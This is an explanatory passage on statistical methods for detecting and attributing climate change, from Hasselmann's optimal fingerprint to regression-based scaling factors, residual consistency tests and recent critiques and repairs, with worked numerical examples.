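Recent work suggests that the models' errors are more serious for regions than for the planet. Laepple, Ziegler and colleagues (2023), in *Regional but not global temperature variability underestimated by climate models*, reviewed the evidence from recent millennia. Models and reconstructions broadly agree about global temperature, but the reconstructions vary more than the models do at individual places over several decades or longer. Faults in the reconstructions could explain part of this gap, but Laepple and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. They argue that real regional variations last longer than simulated ones. If they are right, attribution studies that take their estimates of regional noise from models are biased.

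Hébert and Laepple (2025), in *Lacking oceanic-driven internal multidecadal climate variability is compensated by forced variability*, propose a reason. They compared temperature records with 270 simulations from nine models, removed the variation that tracks carbon dioxide, and studied the remaining swings over 30 to 80 years. Pollution and volcanic eruptions usually change temperatures more over land than over the ocean, which is slow to warm and cool. If such outside causes produced the remaining swings, temperatures should vary more over land. In the middle latitudes, the models show this pattern on average, but in the temperature records the ocean varies more.

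Hébert and Laepple conclude that the ocean itself produced most of these swings. In their view, many models generate too little variation in the ocean, and an overly strong response to pollution and eruptions offsets the shortfall. Such a model can match the total variation of the past century and still have a control run that varies too little, because a control run includes only internal variation.

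This is a serious challenge to the usual noise estimates, but the evidence for it is limited in places. The records cover only a few swings of 30 to 80 years, and the mid-latitude comparison rests on about six independent strips of the globe. Other researchers have used model experiments to argue that pollution and eruptions drove much of the variation in the Atlantic. The finding matters most for attribution in regions near the ocean. It weakens the conclusion about global warming much less, because that warming exceeds the noise by a far larger margin.

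Statisticians have also tried to correct the models' variability. Li and Li (2026), in *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, point out that studies often assume simulated and real variability are the same size, although simulations of the response to forcings frequently vary too much. The usual methods also tend to give margins of error that are too narrow, because they estimate the noise from too few control runs. Li and Li estimate from the data how much simulated and real variability differ. Their correction multiplies all the simulated noise by the same number, so it would not fix a model that varies too much over land and too little over the ocean.

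## Building a fingerprint

With an estimate of the noise, climate scientists can test whether a single quantity, such as global mean temperature, has changed by an unusual amount. But instruments record thousands of quantities, at many places, heights and dates, and greenhouse warming would stand out in some and barely show in others. In 1979 Hasselmann worked out how to combine them into the one number that gives the best chance of detecting a predicted change. *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (Hasselmann, 1993) explained the method more simply and extended it to changes that develop over time.

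### Why the pattern has to come first

The method needs a predicted pattern of change. Without one, analysts can only test whether the climate has changed in any way, and every extra measurement makes a change harder to detect because it adds noise. Hasselmann called this a "needle in a haystack" situation.

Suppose scientists track 1,000 independent quantities, each scaled so that its noise has a typical size of 1. Some cause then shifts the climate by 4 units in one direction, a particular mix of these quantities. Someone who knows the mix can measure the change along that direction, where it is four times the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, noise alone exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 only 5% of the time. The change would pass this threshold about 98% of the time.

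Someone who does not know the mix has to add up the squares of all 1,000 departures from normal. Noise alone brings that total to about 1,000, give or take 45, and the signal adds only 16. A test with the same 5% risk of a false alarm would detect the change about 10% of the time.

Testing each quantity separately does not solve the problem, because about 50 of the 1,000 would pass the threshold by chance. A researcher who searched 1,000 social statistics for unusual changes since the release of ChatGPT would have the same problem. *Techniques of Linear Prediction, With Application to Oceanic and Atmospheric Fields* (Barnett and Hasselmann, 1979) describes a similar trade-off in forecasting, where adding predictors makes a model more skilful but generally makes its results less statistically significant.

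Scientists can choose the pattern even if the data already exist, as long as they do not use the data to choose it. In climate science the pattern usually comes from a model simulation. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021* quotes Bjorn Stevens, who compares this to the search for gravitational waves, where physicists could find an extremely weak signal because they had calculated its form beforehand.

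### How to choose the weights

Hasselmann's method starts with a list of observations, x. Each entry is one variable's departure from normal at one place and time. The predicted signal, g, lists the expected change in each entry. The method also uses the *covariance matrix* of the noise, C, which gives how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

The *detector*, d, is a weighted sum of the observations:

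d = f·x = f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … + fₙxₙ

The list of weights, f, is the *fingerprint*. If all the weights are equal, the detector is a plain average, such as global mean temperature. Many earlier studies in effect used the predicted pattern itself as the weights (f = g). Those weights give the closest fit to the data, but Hasselmann wanted the highest signal-to-noise ratio, and the two goals usually require different weights.

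If the predicted change is present in full, it adds f·g to the detector. The noise adds a random amount with variance fᵀCf, which combines the weighted variances and covariances. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

R² = (f·g)² / (fᵀCf)

Doubling every weight doubles both the signal and the noise, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. We can therefore hold the signal f·g fixed and look for the weights with the least noise.

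Suppose an analyst slightly raises the weight on one measurement and lowers the weight on another, so that the total signal stays the same. Raising weight i adds signal in proportion to gᵢ, and it adds noise variance in proportion to the matching entry of Cf. If one measurement adds less noise per unit of signal than another, moving weight towards it reduces the noise. The weights are optimal when no such move helps, which requires the noise added per unit of signal to be the same for every measurement. Cf must then be proportional to g, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the optimal fingerprint:

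f = C⁻¹g

With these weights, the squared ratio is gᵀC⁻¹g. If the noise is independent across measurements, each weight is the predicted change in that measurement divided by the variance of its noise.

Other researchers arrived at the same weights from different starting points. T. L. Bell looked for the best weighted average in 1982, and Gerald North's group designed a filter in 1995. *Comparison of Statistically Optimal Approaches to Detecting Anthropogenic Climate Change* (Hegerl and North, 1997) showed that all three methods have the same mathematical core, and that engineers use similar techniques to process radio and radar signals.

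### A worked example

In an invented example with two regions, a model predicts that region A will warm by 1°C and region B by 0.5°C, so g = (1, 0.5). Weather noise is typically 2°C in region A, a variance of 4, and 0.5°C in region B, a variance of 0.25. The noise in one region is independent of the noise in the other.

Dividing each predicted change by the region's noise variance gives weights of 1/4 = 0.25 for region A and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for region B. The signal in the detector is 0.25 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.25. The noise variance is 0.25² × 4 + 2² × 0.25 = 1.25, so the typical noise is √1.25 = 1.12 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.25/1.12 = 1.12.

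If the analyst uses the predicted pattern as the weights, the signal is also 1.25 (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). But the noise variance is 1² × 4 + 0.5² × 0.25 = 4.06, so the typical noise is 2.02 and the ratio is only 0.62.

Now suppose the signal grows by 0.05 of g each year. With the optimal fingerprint, the ratio grows by about 0.056 a year and passes 1.96 after about 35 years. With the predicted pattern as the weights, the ratio takes about 63 years to pass 1.96. The table compares these two choices with some simpler ones.

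| Detector | Weights (A, B) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Years to reach 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A alone | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 78 |
| Predicted pattern | (1, 0.5) | 0.62 | 63 |
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 54 |
| Region B alone | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 39 |
| Optimal fingerprint | (0.25, 2) | 1.12 | 35 |

Weighting the regions by the predicted pattern is worse here than ignoring region A, because it gives the most weight to the noisiest measurement. The years are when the expected signal reaches the threshold, and noise could make the actual date earlier or later.

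### Noise that regions share

Real regions share much of their weather, which can even make a region's optimal weight negative. If the noise in regions A and B has a correlation of 0.9, the optimal weights are about −1.05 for region A and 5.79 for region B, and the ratio rises to 1.36.

The negative weight on region A reduces noise; it does not mean that the model predicts cooling there. When region A is unusually warm, region B is probably warm for the same reason, so subtracting some of A's temperature removes part of B's noise. It also removes some signal, but in this case the gain is larger.

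With thousands of measurements, it helps to describe the noise in terms of patterns that vary independently of one another, called *empirical orthogonal functions*, or EOFs. El Niño, for example, affects many places at once and could appear largely as a single pattern. After rewriting the signal in terms of these patterns, the analyst divides each part of it by the variance of the matching noise pattern, a calculation as simple as the one in the first example.

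### Weighting different years

Hasselmann's 1979 method dealt with a fixed change in the climate. In 1993 he included time by treating the same measurement in different years as separate entries in the list. The formula stays the same, but C now also has to describe how the noise in one year relates to the noise in other years.

He illustrated this with a signal that grows in a straight line over 100 time steps. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, fitting an ordinary trend line works best. If the noise is strongly persistent, as climate noise often is, the best fingerprint gives more weight to the beginning and end of the record. In the extreme case, it uses only the first and last values. This would happen if the ocean kept every random push from the weather, because the values in between would show the temperature's path but add nothing to the estimate of the total change.

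The gain from optimal weights depends on how persistent the noise is. In one of Hasselmann's examples, with slow, persistent noise, the optimal weights gave a squared ratio 3.5 times as large as the trend line's, which nearly doubles the ratio itself. In another, with faster oscillations that died away quickly, the squared ratio was only 4% larger. Hasselmann ignored measurement errors because they are usually small compared with climate variability, but they matter more if a result depends on the two ends of a record.

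### What happens if the prediction is wrong

Detection does not require the model to predict the right amount of warming. If it had predicted (2, 1) in the worked example, both weights would double and the ratio would stay the same.

An error in the shape of the pattern slows detection. Suppose the true signal is (1, 0.5), but the model predicts that region B will hardly warm and gives (1, 0.1). The weights become (0.25, 0.4) and the ratio falls from 1.12 to 0.84, so detection takes about 47 years instead of 35. But a wrong pattern does not normally raise the risk of a false alarm. If the climate has not changed, the weighted sum will pass the threshold 5% of the time with any fixed set of weights, as long as the analyst has estimated the noise correctly.

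This makes detection fairly robust to poor models, but it does not identify the cause, since a brighter sun could also push the detector over the threshold.

The detector might also pass the threshold mainly because of a few low-noise measurements. In the worked example, region B supplies 80% of the expected signal. In 1979 Hasselmann treated such a result as evidence only for the low-noise part of the pattern, since the data cannot confirm the rest. In 1993 he preferred to treat it as evidence for the whole predicted pattern, though he thought either view defensible. The stricter 1979 reading is safer for claims about a particular region, because a detection based mostly on region B provides little evidence about region A. Hasselmann expected policymakers to want evidence about their own regions, and suggested testing regional predictions separately.

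### Using several patterns

Researchers often need more than one pattern. Different models may predict different patterns, or researchers may want to separate the effects of greenhouse gases from those of sulphate pollution, whose tiny airborne particles (aerosols) reflect sunlight. Hasselmann uses the same formula to build a fingerprint for each pattern, then calculates a detector for each fingerprint.

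The patterns usually overlap, because most influences on the climate warm or cool large parts of the planet at once. Analysts therefore solve for the strength of all the patterns together, much as a shopper can work out the prices of apples and pears from two receipts with different mixes of the two.

Every added pattern also makes it easier for noise to produce a large result by chance, so the threshold has to rise. At the 5% level, the squared test value has to exceed 3.8 (the square of 1.96) for one pattern, 6.0 for two and 18.3 for ten. Hasselmann recommended starting with one pattern and adding others one at a time for as long as the combined result remained significant.

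### Cutting off poorly estimated noise

The formula uses the true C, but scientists have to estimate it from limited data. A grid of 1,000 places has a covariance matrix with 500,500 different entries. A 1,000-year control run provides at most 33 separate 30-year trends for estimating them.

With so few samples, some noise patterns look much quieter than they really are, and the formula gives these the most weight. Suppose a short control run puts region B's variance at 0.05 instead of its true value of 0.25. The weights become (0.25, 10), and the true ratio falls only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.04. But if the analyst also uses the faulty estimate to judge the result, the ratio appears to be 2.29, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 37%. Using a separate, accurate noise estimate for the final test brings that chance back to 5%, leaving only the small loss in the ratio.

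Analysts also limit the damage by keeping only a few large-scale patterns. Hegerl and North describe a study that kept ten, which they found consistent with an example from Bell in which the best number for 26 independent samples was 11. Keeping too few patterns leaves the method little room to improve on a plain average, while keeping too many makes it favour patterns whose natural variability only appears low. The patterns they keep must also be able to represent the predicted signal, which the main patterns of natural variability may not do well.

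A cruder option is to weight each place by its own variability and ignore how places vary together. This gives up some sensitivity but avoids estimating most of C.

The same limit would apply to twenty years of annual data on thirty social indicators. The covariance matrix would have 465 different entries, and researchers would have only twenty observations to estimate them from, or effectively fewer if the years were correlated. They would have to combine the indicators into a few measures before looking for an effect of AI.

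### The first tests on observed warming

*Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method* (Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues, 1996) applied the method to the warming seen in thermometer records. Other researchers had already tried it on sea surface temperatures and on simulated ocean data. Gabriele Hegerl and colleagues took their predicted pattern from a simulation with rising greenhouse gases and compared it with global maps of near-surface temperature trends over periods of 15 to 30 years. They estimated the noise from long control runs and from observations with an estimate of the greenhouse signal removed.

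They rejected natural variability as an explanation for the 20-year and 30-year trends ending in 1994, with a risk of error below 2.5% to 5%, depending on the noise estimate. The 5% figure came from one control run with a questionable extreme event. They cautioned that their noise estimates were still uncertain, and that they could not attribute the warming to greenhouse gases alone without knowing more about the effects of the sun, volcanoes and sulphate pollution.

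They also described their result as the probability that natural variability had caused the warming, which is a common mistake. The test gives the probability of such a large trend if only natural variability is at work. To get the probability of a cause, one also has to judge how likely greenhouse warming was before seeing the data. Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues (1997), in *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis of greenhouse gas*, acknowledged this problem but kept to conventional tests because they saw no statistical basis for choosing that starting probability.

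The 1997 study used a newer model and included sulphate pollution. The team simulated the years 1880 to 2049 once with greenhouse gases alone and twice with sulphates as well. They took the main pattern of change from the simulations with both influences, kept ten large-scale patterns, and built the fingerprint using noise from an older model's 1,000-year control run. Then they applied it to temperature trends from 1966 to 1995, over the roughly 75% of the globe with enough data.

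The optimal fingerprint had negative weights south of Greenland and into northern Europe. As in the example with shared noise, these weights did not mean that the model predicted cooling there. The predicted pattern had only reduced warming south of Greenland.

The observed trend passed the 97.5% significance level with every available noise estimate. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios for three choices of weights. It omits the control run that the team used to build the fingerprint, because including that run would have made the result look stronger than it was.

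| Source of the noise estimate | Equal weights (global average) | Predicted pattern | Optimal fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Hamburg model | 5.14 | 5.66 | 4.87 |
| US model (GFDL) | 4.28 | 4.57 | 4.47 |
| British model (Hadley Centre) | 3.21 | 3.35 | 4.36 |
| Observations, greenhouse signal removed | 2.99 | 3.20 | 3.40 |

The optimal fingerprint beat the predicted pattern in only two of the four rows. The models differed in how temperatures naturally vary over several decades, so weights that suited one model's noise did not always suit another's. The 1996 study had reported gains of 10 to 30% in most cases. The improvement was modest because both the predicted and the observed changes were mostly a rise in the global average, which even equal weights could detect.

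This may help explain why von Storch (2022), in *From Decoding Turbulence to Unveiling the Fingerprint of Climate Change*, writes that scientists "hardly ever used" the optimising step. That seems too strong, since both of these studies used it, and he co-wrote one of them. Optimising helps more when the signal is weak. Hegerl and North give the example of the 11-year solar cycle, whose effect on surface temperature was too small to detect with simpler methods.

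The detector had also passed the same limits during the warming of the early twentieth century, when greenhouse gas concentrations were much lower. Hegerl and colleagues thought an unusually large natural swing had combined with a small outside influence, perhaps from the sun as well as greenhouse gases. They also pointed out that noise will occasionally pass any threshold if a record is long enough. An unusual trend in a period researchers specified beforehand, such as the latest 30 years, is therefore stronger evidence than one that turns up somewhere in a long record.

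### Separating greenhouse gases from sulphates

A single fingerprint could not show whether sulphate pollution had affected the trend. The predicted patterns with and without sulphates had a correlation of 0.93, mostly because both included overall warming. When the team subtracted the global average from each, the correlation fell to 0.32. They therefore built a second fingerprint from the part of the sulphate simulations that was statistically independent of the greenhouse pattern. This second fingerprint mainly captured weaker warming in the northern middle latitudes, where industry emitted most of the sulphur.

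The evidence for this second pattern in annual trends was limited. An earlier version of the study, *On multi-fingerprint detection and attribution* (Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues, 1996), detected it at the 90% level with most but not all noise estimates. The team expected the effect to be clearer in summer, when there is more sunlight for the particles to reflect, and over a longer period.

The pattern and size of the 50-year summer trend matched the simulations with both greenhouse gases and sulphates. The trend was inconsistent with greenhouse gases alone at the 95% level for every noise estimate. The trend from 1943 to 1992 was also inconsistent with changes in the sun alone, at an estimated 90% level.

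These results depended much more on the quality of the predictions than the detection of warming did, because errors in the predicted patterns would only make warming harder to detect but could lead researchers to attribute it to the wrong cause. The simulations left out the effect of sulphates on clouds, which scientists thought might be as large as the sulphate effect that was included. Estimates of past changes in the sun were disputed, and the team could not isolate a reliable solar pattern from the noise, so they described the sun's effect using the two patterns they already had. The sulphate pattern also reflected a forecast of heavy future pollution in China, because the team had used the whole simulation up to 2049 to get a clearer signal.

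## Assigning the change to a cause

A detector that passes its threshold shows that the climate has changed in roughly the predicted way, but a brighter sun could have caused a similar change. Hasselmann (1997), in *Multi-pattern fingerprint method for detection and attribution of climate change*, treated attribution as a process of elimination. Analysts list the candidate causes, predict a pattern for each, and test whether the observations are consistent with each pattern and with no change at all. They attribute the change to one candidate only if they can reject all the others on the list.

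This lets researchers judge each candidate cause, but several causes act on the climate at once, and people also want to know how much each contributed. In 1999 Myles Allen and Simon Tett recast the optimal fingerprint as a regression, the standard statistical method for dividing an outcome among several influences. Most attribution studies since have used some version of their regression method.

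### Observations as a sum of causes

The regression treats the observations as a weighted sum of the predicted responses, plus noise:

x = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + u

As before, x is the list of observed changes. Each g is now the whole pattern that models predict for one cause, so g₁ might be the response to greenhouse gases and g₂ the response to the sun and volcanoes. The last term, u, is internal variability.

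Each β is a *scaling factor*, the number by which a model's predicted response must be multiplied to match the observations. According to the IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007), scaling factors allow for errors in the strength of a forcing and of the model's response to it. If a model warms twice as much as it should, its scaling factor should be near 0.5, and the analysis still works as long as the predicted pattern has the right shape.

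Analysts choose the factors that leave the smallest mismatch, judging each part of the mismatch against the noise they expect there. With one cause, the best factor is the detector from the previous section divided by the value it would have if the prediction were exactly right:

β = f·x / f·g

With several causes, analysts put the patterns side by side in a table G and solve for all the factors together:

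β = (GᵀC⁻¹G)⁻¹GᵀC⁻¹x

Suppose that, for the two invented regions from the previous section, the model later predicts a warming of 4°C in region A and 2°C in region B. The typical noise is still 2°C in A and 0.5°C in B, and thermometers show warming of 3°C and 2.2°C. The weights are 4/4 = 1 and 2/0.25 = 8, so the detector equals 3 + 17.6 = 20.6. If the measurements had matched the prediction exactly, it would have equaled 4 + 16 = 20, so the scaling factor is 20.6/20 = 1.03. Its standard error is 1/√20 = 0.22, which gives a 95% interval of 0.59 to 1.47.

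This interval excludes 0, so the analyst has detected the predicted response. It also includes 1, so the size of the response is consistent with the model. An interval of 0.3 to 0.7 would mean the response is real but smaller than the model predicts. An interval of −0.2 to 1.4 would be consistent with both the full predicted effect and no effect.

Researchers used to require an interval that included 1 before attributing a change. Jones, Stott and Mitchell (2016), in *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming*, note that many now consider this unnecessary if experts can explain the difference in size. Ruling out other plausible causes is still important.

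### Estimates for greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural forcings

Gillett, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues (2021), in *Constraining human contributions to observed warming since the pre-industrial period*, applied the method to temperatures from 1850 to 2019. They averaged the observations over the globe and over five-year periods, which left 34 values. Thirteen climate models supplied the predictions, with separate simulations for aerosols, for natural forcings and for all forcings together. The team subtracted the aerosol and natural responses from the combined response to get the greenhouse gas response, which therefore also includes the effects of ozone and land use.

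The table gives their results for the average of the thirteen models. The last column compares 2010–2019 with 1850–1900 and gives 90% ranges.

| Cause | Scaling factor | Contribution to warming |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, ozone and land use | Close to 1 (detected) | 1.2 to 1.9°C |
| Aerosols | 0.76 (detected) | −0.7 to −0.1°C |
| Sun and volcanoes | Interval includes 0 (not detected) | −0.01 to 0.06°C |

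The intervals for greenhouse gases and aerosols both include 1. The best estimate of 0.76 for aerosols suggests that the models exaggerate aerosol cooling by about 30% (1/0.76 = 1.32). When the team combined all human influences into a single pattern, they attributed 0.9 to 1.3°C of warming to people, compared with observed warming of 1.1°C.

Each contribution is the scaling factor multiplied by the simulated change between the two periods. For natural forcings, that change is close to zero, so the contribution has a narrow range even though the scaling factor is uncertain. This result does not mean that volcanoes have no effect on the climate.

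Gillett and colleagues also tested the method on cases with a known answer. They treated each of 105 simulations as if it were the real climate, and used the twelve models that had not produced it to estimate how much each cause had contributed. The 90% ranges were consistent with the true answer 91% of the time for greenhouse gases, 90% for aerosols and 79% for natural forcings, so the ranges for natural forcings are probably too narrow. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but the test would not detect an error that all thirteen models share.

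Results from single models were less consistent. The team detected the combined human influence with twelve of the thirteen models. The exception had an unrealistic temperature history, with almost no warming before 1980. When the team separated the causes, they detected the influence of greenhouse gases with eleven models but that of aerosols with only six.

### Noise in the predicted patterns

The predictions contain noise too, because a simulation with rising greenhouse gases produces its own random weather and ocean swings. Modellers reduce this noise by averaging several runs that start from slightly different conditions. Averaging n runs divides the variance of the noise by n, but computing time limits the number of runs. One of the models in the 2021 study had a single aerosol run, which may be why its scaling factors were so uncertain.

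Ordinary regression does not account for this noise, so it tends to give scaling factors that are too small. The random variations in a prediction do not match those in the observations, so shrinking the prediction reduces the mismatch. Suppose the predicted signal in each measurement is typically as large as the noise. Averaging four runs then leaves noise with a quarter of the signal's variance. If the true scaling factor is 1, ordinary regression gives about 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 with four runs and 0.98 with 50.

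In 2003 Allen and Peter Stott dealt with this by using *total least squares*, which allows for noise on both sides of the equation. Analysts choose the scaling factors that minimise

(squared mismatch, in units of noise variance) / (1 + β₁²/n₁ + β₂²/n₂ + …)

The 1 in the denominator represents noise in the observations. Each other term represents noise in one prediction, which shrinks with more runs and grows with the square of the scaling factor. In the example with four runs, a factor of 0.8 leaves an average squared mismatch of 1.20 per measurement, while the true factor of 1 leaves 1.25, so 0.8 fits better under ordinary regression. Total least squares divides these mismatches by 1.16 and 1.25 respectively, which gives 1.03 and 1.00, so the true factor fits better.

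The correction relies on simulated noise being the same size as real noise. If the models produce too much or too little noise, the denominator is wrong and the scaling factors can still be biased.

### When different mixes of causes fit equally well

Suppose models predict that greenhouse gases warm the planet by 1.5°C and aerosols cool it by 0.5°C, and the observed warming is 1°C. Scaling factors of 1 and 1 fit exactly, but so do 0.8 and 0.4 (1.2 − 0.2), and 1.2 and 1.6 (1.8 − 0.8). If the two patterns had the same shape in space and time, no amount of data could show which mix was right, and statisticians would call the estimates *degenerate*.

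Real patterns are similar but not identical, so the scaling factors are uncertain but can still be estimated. If two patterns have a correlation of r, the interval for each factor is 1/√(1 − r²) times as wide as it would be if the patterns were uncorrelated. Hegerl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 in 1997 between their predictions with and without sulphates, which makes the intervals about 2.7 times as wide.

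Differences between the hemispheres help separate the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols, because industry has released most aerosols in the north. In *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems* (2026), a theoretical study based on 20,000 simulations, this asymmetry makes the aerosol effect identifiable. Once aerosol forcing fades in those simulations, the interval for its scaling factor becomes very wide. The benefit is smaller in real data. When Gillett and colleagues used separate averages for each hemisphere, the width of the range for greenhouse warming fell from 0.79°C to 0.68°C.

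The total human effect is easier to estimate than its parts. In the 2021 study, its range was 0.38°C wide, about half the width of the range for greenhouse gases alone. The range is narrower because an overestimate of greenhouse warming usually comes with an overestimate of aerosol cooling, and the two errors largely cancel.

Jones and colleagues compared fifteen models over the twentieth century to see why models gave such different answers when researchers separated the human causes. The predicted patterns for greenhouse gases were similar, with correlations between models of 0.68 to 0.97. For the other human influences, mainly aerosols, the correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.87, so some models predicted very different patterns. Scaling factors can't correct these differences because they change only the size of a pattern, not its shape.

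The results were steadier with only two patterns, one for greenhouse gases and one for everything else. With the average of the models, greenhouse gases accounted for 0.87 to 1.22°C of warming per century, and the other influences for 0.22 to 0.54°C of cooling. The observed warming was 0.65°C per century. But putting several causes into one pattern assumes that they all need the same scaling factor, which is wrong if models exaggerate aerosol cooling but simulate the effect of volcanoes correctly.

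Ribes, Zwiers and colleagues (2017) question whether regression is the right tool in *A new statistical approach to climate change detection and attribution*. They object that it treats the size of each response as completely unknown, although we know from physics that greenhouse gases warm the planet. A regression can therefore produce a negative scaling factor even when everyone agrees on the direction of the effect. It also usually assumes that the modelled shape of each pattern is correct, apart from random noise.

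The alternative from Ribes and colleagues uses the spread between models to measure uncertainty in the size and shape of their predictions, then combines those predictions with the observations. For 1951 to 2010, they attributed 0.67°C of warming to people, give or take 0.12°C, compared with an observed 0.65°C. This supports the regression results, but it isn't a fully independent check, because the method relies on the models' predictions even more than regression does. They warn that their way of measuring the spread may be unsuitable if the models share large errors.

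Someone testing AI's effect on jobs or institutions would face the same difficulty if another cause had affected the same places in the same years.

### The residual consistency test

All these intervals depend on the noise estimate. In the first version of the two-region example, with weights of 0.25 and 2, the analyst took the noise variance in region B to be 0.25. Suppose the true variance is 1, and the estimate is too low because the climate model that supplied it varies too little.

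The analyst believes the detector's noise variance is 1.25, and so sets the 5% threshold at 1.96 × √1.25 = 2.19. The true variance is 0.25² × 4 + 2² × 1 = 4.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.06. The threshold is only 1.06 times that, so noise alone will pass it about 29% of the time, instead of the 5% the analyst expects. A second control run from the same model would not help, because it would also vary too little.

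Allen and Tett proposed checking the noise estimate against the real climate. After fitting the scaling factors, the analyst subtracts the scaled predictions from the observations. If the predictions are right, what remains is the climate's own variability, and it should be about as large as the control runs suggest. The *residual consistency test* adds up the squares of these leftovers, weighted by the estimated noise:

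r² = ûᵀC⁻¹û

Here û is the list of leftovers. If the noise estimate is right, r² follows a chi-squared distribution, the usual one for a sum of squared random values. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of noise patterns in the analysis minus the number of causes. With ten noise patterns and two causes, r² should be around 8, and a value above 15.5 would be a warning at the 5% level.

In the example with a scaling factor of 1.03, the leftovers are −1.12°C in region A and 0.14°C in region B. Squaring each leftover, dividing it by its region's noise variance and adding the two results gives 0.39, far below the 3.84 threshold for one degree of freedom.

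The test needs plenty of data to work well. With only two regions, it would catch the error in region B's variance 12% of the time. That error makes the variance of the detector 3.4 times as large as the analyst thinks, but the variance of the leftovers only 1.6 times as large, because the fit absorbs noise that resembles the signal. With twenty independent pairs of measurements like these, the test would catch the error more than 90% of the time.

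A failed test also doesn't show which part of the analysis is wrong. Gillett and colleagues found larger residuals than expected with six of their thirteen models, though the average of all the models passed. They suggest that the six may have simulated too cool a climate in the middle of the twentieth century. If so, the predicted response would be wrong, and the noise estimate could still be sound.

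### McKitrick's criticism and a reply

In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick argued that Allen and Tett had misstated the Gauss–Markov theorem, on which their method relied, and that the method could not meet the theorem's conditions. Under those conditions, a regression's estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and have the smallest variance of any unbiased estimates of their kind. Chen, Chen and Mu (2022) reviewed the method in response to McKitrick.

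One of McKitrick's objections was that Allen and Tett had left out the condition that the noise must average zero whatever the predicted patterns are. The condition fails if analysts omit a cause whose pattern resembles that of a cause they include. For example, if some unknown influence had warmed the planet steadily since 1950, the regression would attribute much of that warming to greenhouse gases. McKitrick pointed out that nobody in the field had tested this condition.

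Chen and colleagues think Allen and Tett assumed the condition without stating it. They show that estimating the noise from control runs adds no bias as long as the runs are independent of the observations, and they consider that independence a reasonable assumption. This answers part of the objection, but analysts still have to assume they have not left out an important cause from the fairly short list of physically possible ones.

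McKitrick also objected to the noise estimate. Because analysts keep only the largest noise patterns, their estimate cannot match the real noise exactly. The runs also come from models that already assume greenhouse gases have a large effect, and McKitrick argued that nobody can use such models to work out what the statistics would look like if greenhouse gases had no effect.

The second of these points is weaker than the first. A control run holds greenhouse gases constant, so the model's response to rising concentrations does not directly affect the estimate of noise. The model's general behaviour affects its variability, but feedbacks that amplify greenhouse warming may also amplify natural swings, which would make warming harder to detect. The reliability of the noise estimate depends on whether simulated variability matches real variability.

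This match is Chen and colleagues' second condition, and they consider it harder to defend than independence. They find that if it fails, the scaling factors are still right on average but no longer have the smallest possible variance, so the method is no longer "optimal". That is true of the estimates, but the intervals can still be wrong. In the two-region example, the faulty variance raised the false alarm rate to 29% without biasing the detector.

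Chen and colleagues point out an advantage of estimating the noise from control runs. Economists usually estimate it from the residuals of the regression itself, so the effect of any cause they have omitted contaminates the estimate. Control runs are separate simulations, so an estimate from them avoids this problem.

McKitrick's last main complaint was about the residual consistency test. Allen and Tett had described its null hypothesis, the claim under test, as the control simulation being "an adequate representation of variability in the real world". McKitrick found this too vague to test and noted that they had not proved which distribution r² should follow, so a low r² gave no assurance that the regression was sound.

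Chen and colleagues give a precise version of the hypothesis, that the covariance matrix of the simulated noise equals that of the real noise. Under that hypothesis, they derive the chi-squared distribution that Allen and Tett had used. But they agree that nobody knows how good the test is at finding errors, and they suspect that the likelihood ratio test, another standard test, would do better. Passing the test is therefore modest evidence for the noise estimate and does not rule out an omitted cause.

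### What recent papers change

The statisticians Haoran Li and Yan Li have published three sets of repairs since 2025. All three deal with the shortage of control runs.

Li and Li (2025), in *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution*, address confidence intervals that are too narrow. They add the same amount to every measurement's estimated variance, which keeps patterns whose noise is underestimated from dominating the result. They choose the amount that makes the scaling factors most precise, then widen the intervals to allow for errors in the noise estimate. In simulations with 50 control runs, a typical number, their 95% intervals contained the true factor about 91% of the time. Two existing methods fell short with 50 runs, even after a correction, and needed roughly 100 to 200 to reach 95%.

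The two 2026 papers also allow simulated and real variability to differ in size. In the August paper, Li and Li found that models varied too much in most of the regions studied. Laepple and colleagues, by contrast, found that regional temperatures in models vary too little over several decades or longer. Both findings could be right, because Li and Li's estimate comes from five-year averages over 70 years and mostly reflects shorter swings.

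Li and Li also designed a new residual consistency test. When they supplied the amount by which the models exaggerated variability, the test gave false warnings in 5 to 8% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. When they estimated that amount from the data, the rate rose to about 15%. On real temperatures, the three smaller North American regions passed, while the globe, the northern hemisphere, its middle latitudes and Eurasia failed by a small margin. They think a single correction for variability may not suit every part of a large area.

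Li and Li (2026) published a different repair in September, in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*. They assume that a few large patterns, such as El Niño, produce much of the noise. Short control runs tend to exaggerate these patterns, and Li and Li correct for that. With this correction, the same four large areas failed the residual test again, this time clearly.

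All three papers use temperatures from 1951 to 2020, so comparing them shows which conclusions depend on the method. Every method used in the 2025 and September 2026 papers detected human influence in all eight areas studied, from the whole globe to eastern North America, so that conclusion is robust to the choice of method.

It is much less certain that the models get the size of the human effect right. In 2025 Li and Li concluded that models overestimate it in the northern hemisphere. In both 2026 papers they concluded that models underestimate it there, using the same temperature dataset and the same generation of climate models. The September results also suggest that models overestimate it in North America. Since the large areas fail the residual test, it would be unwise to treat any of their scaling factors as a precise measure of model error.

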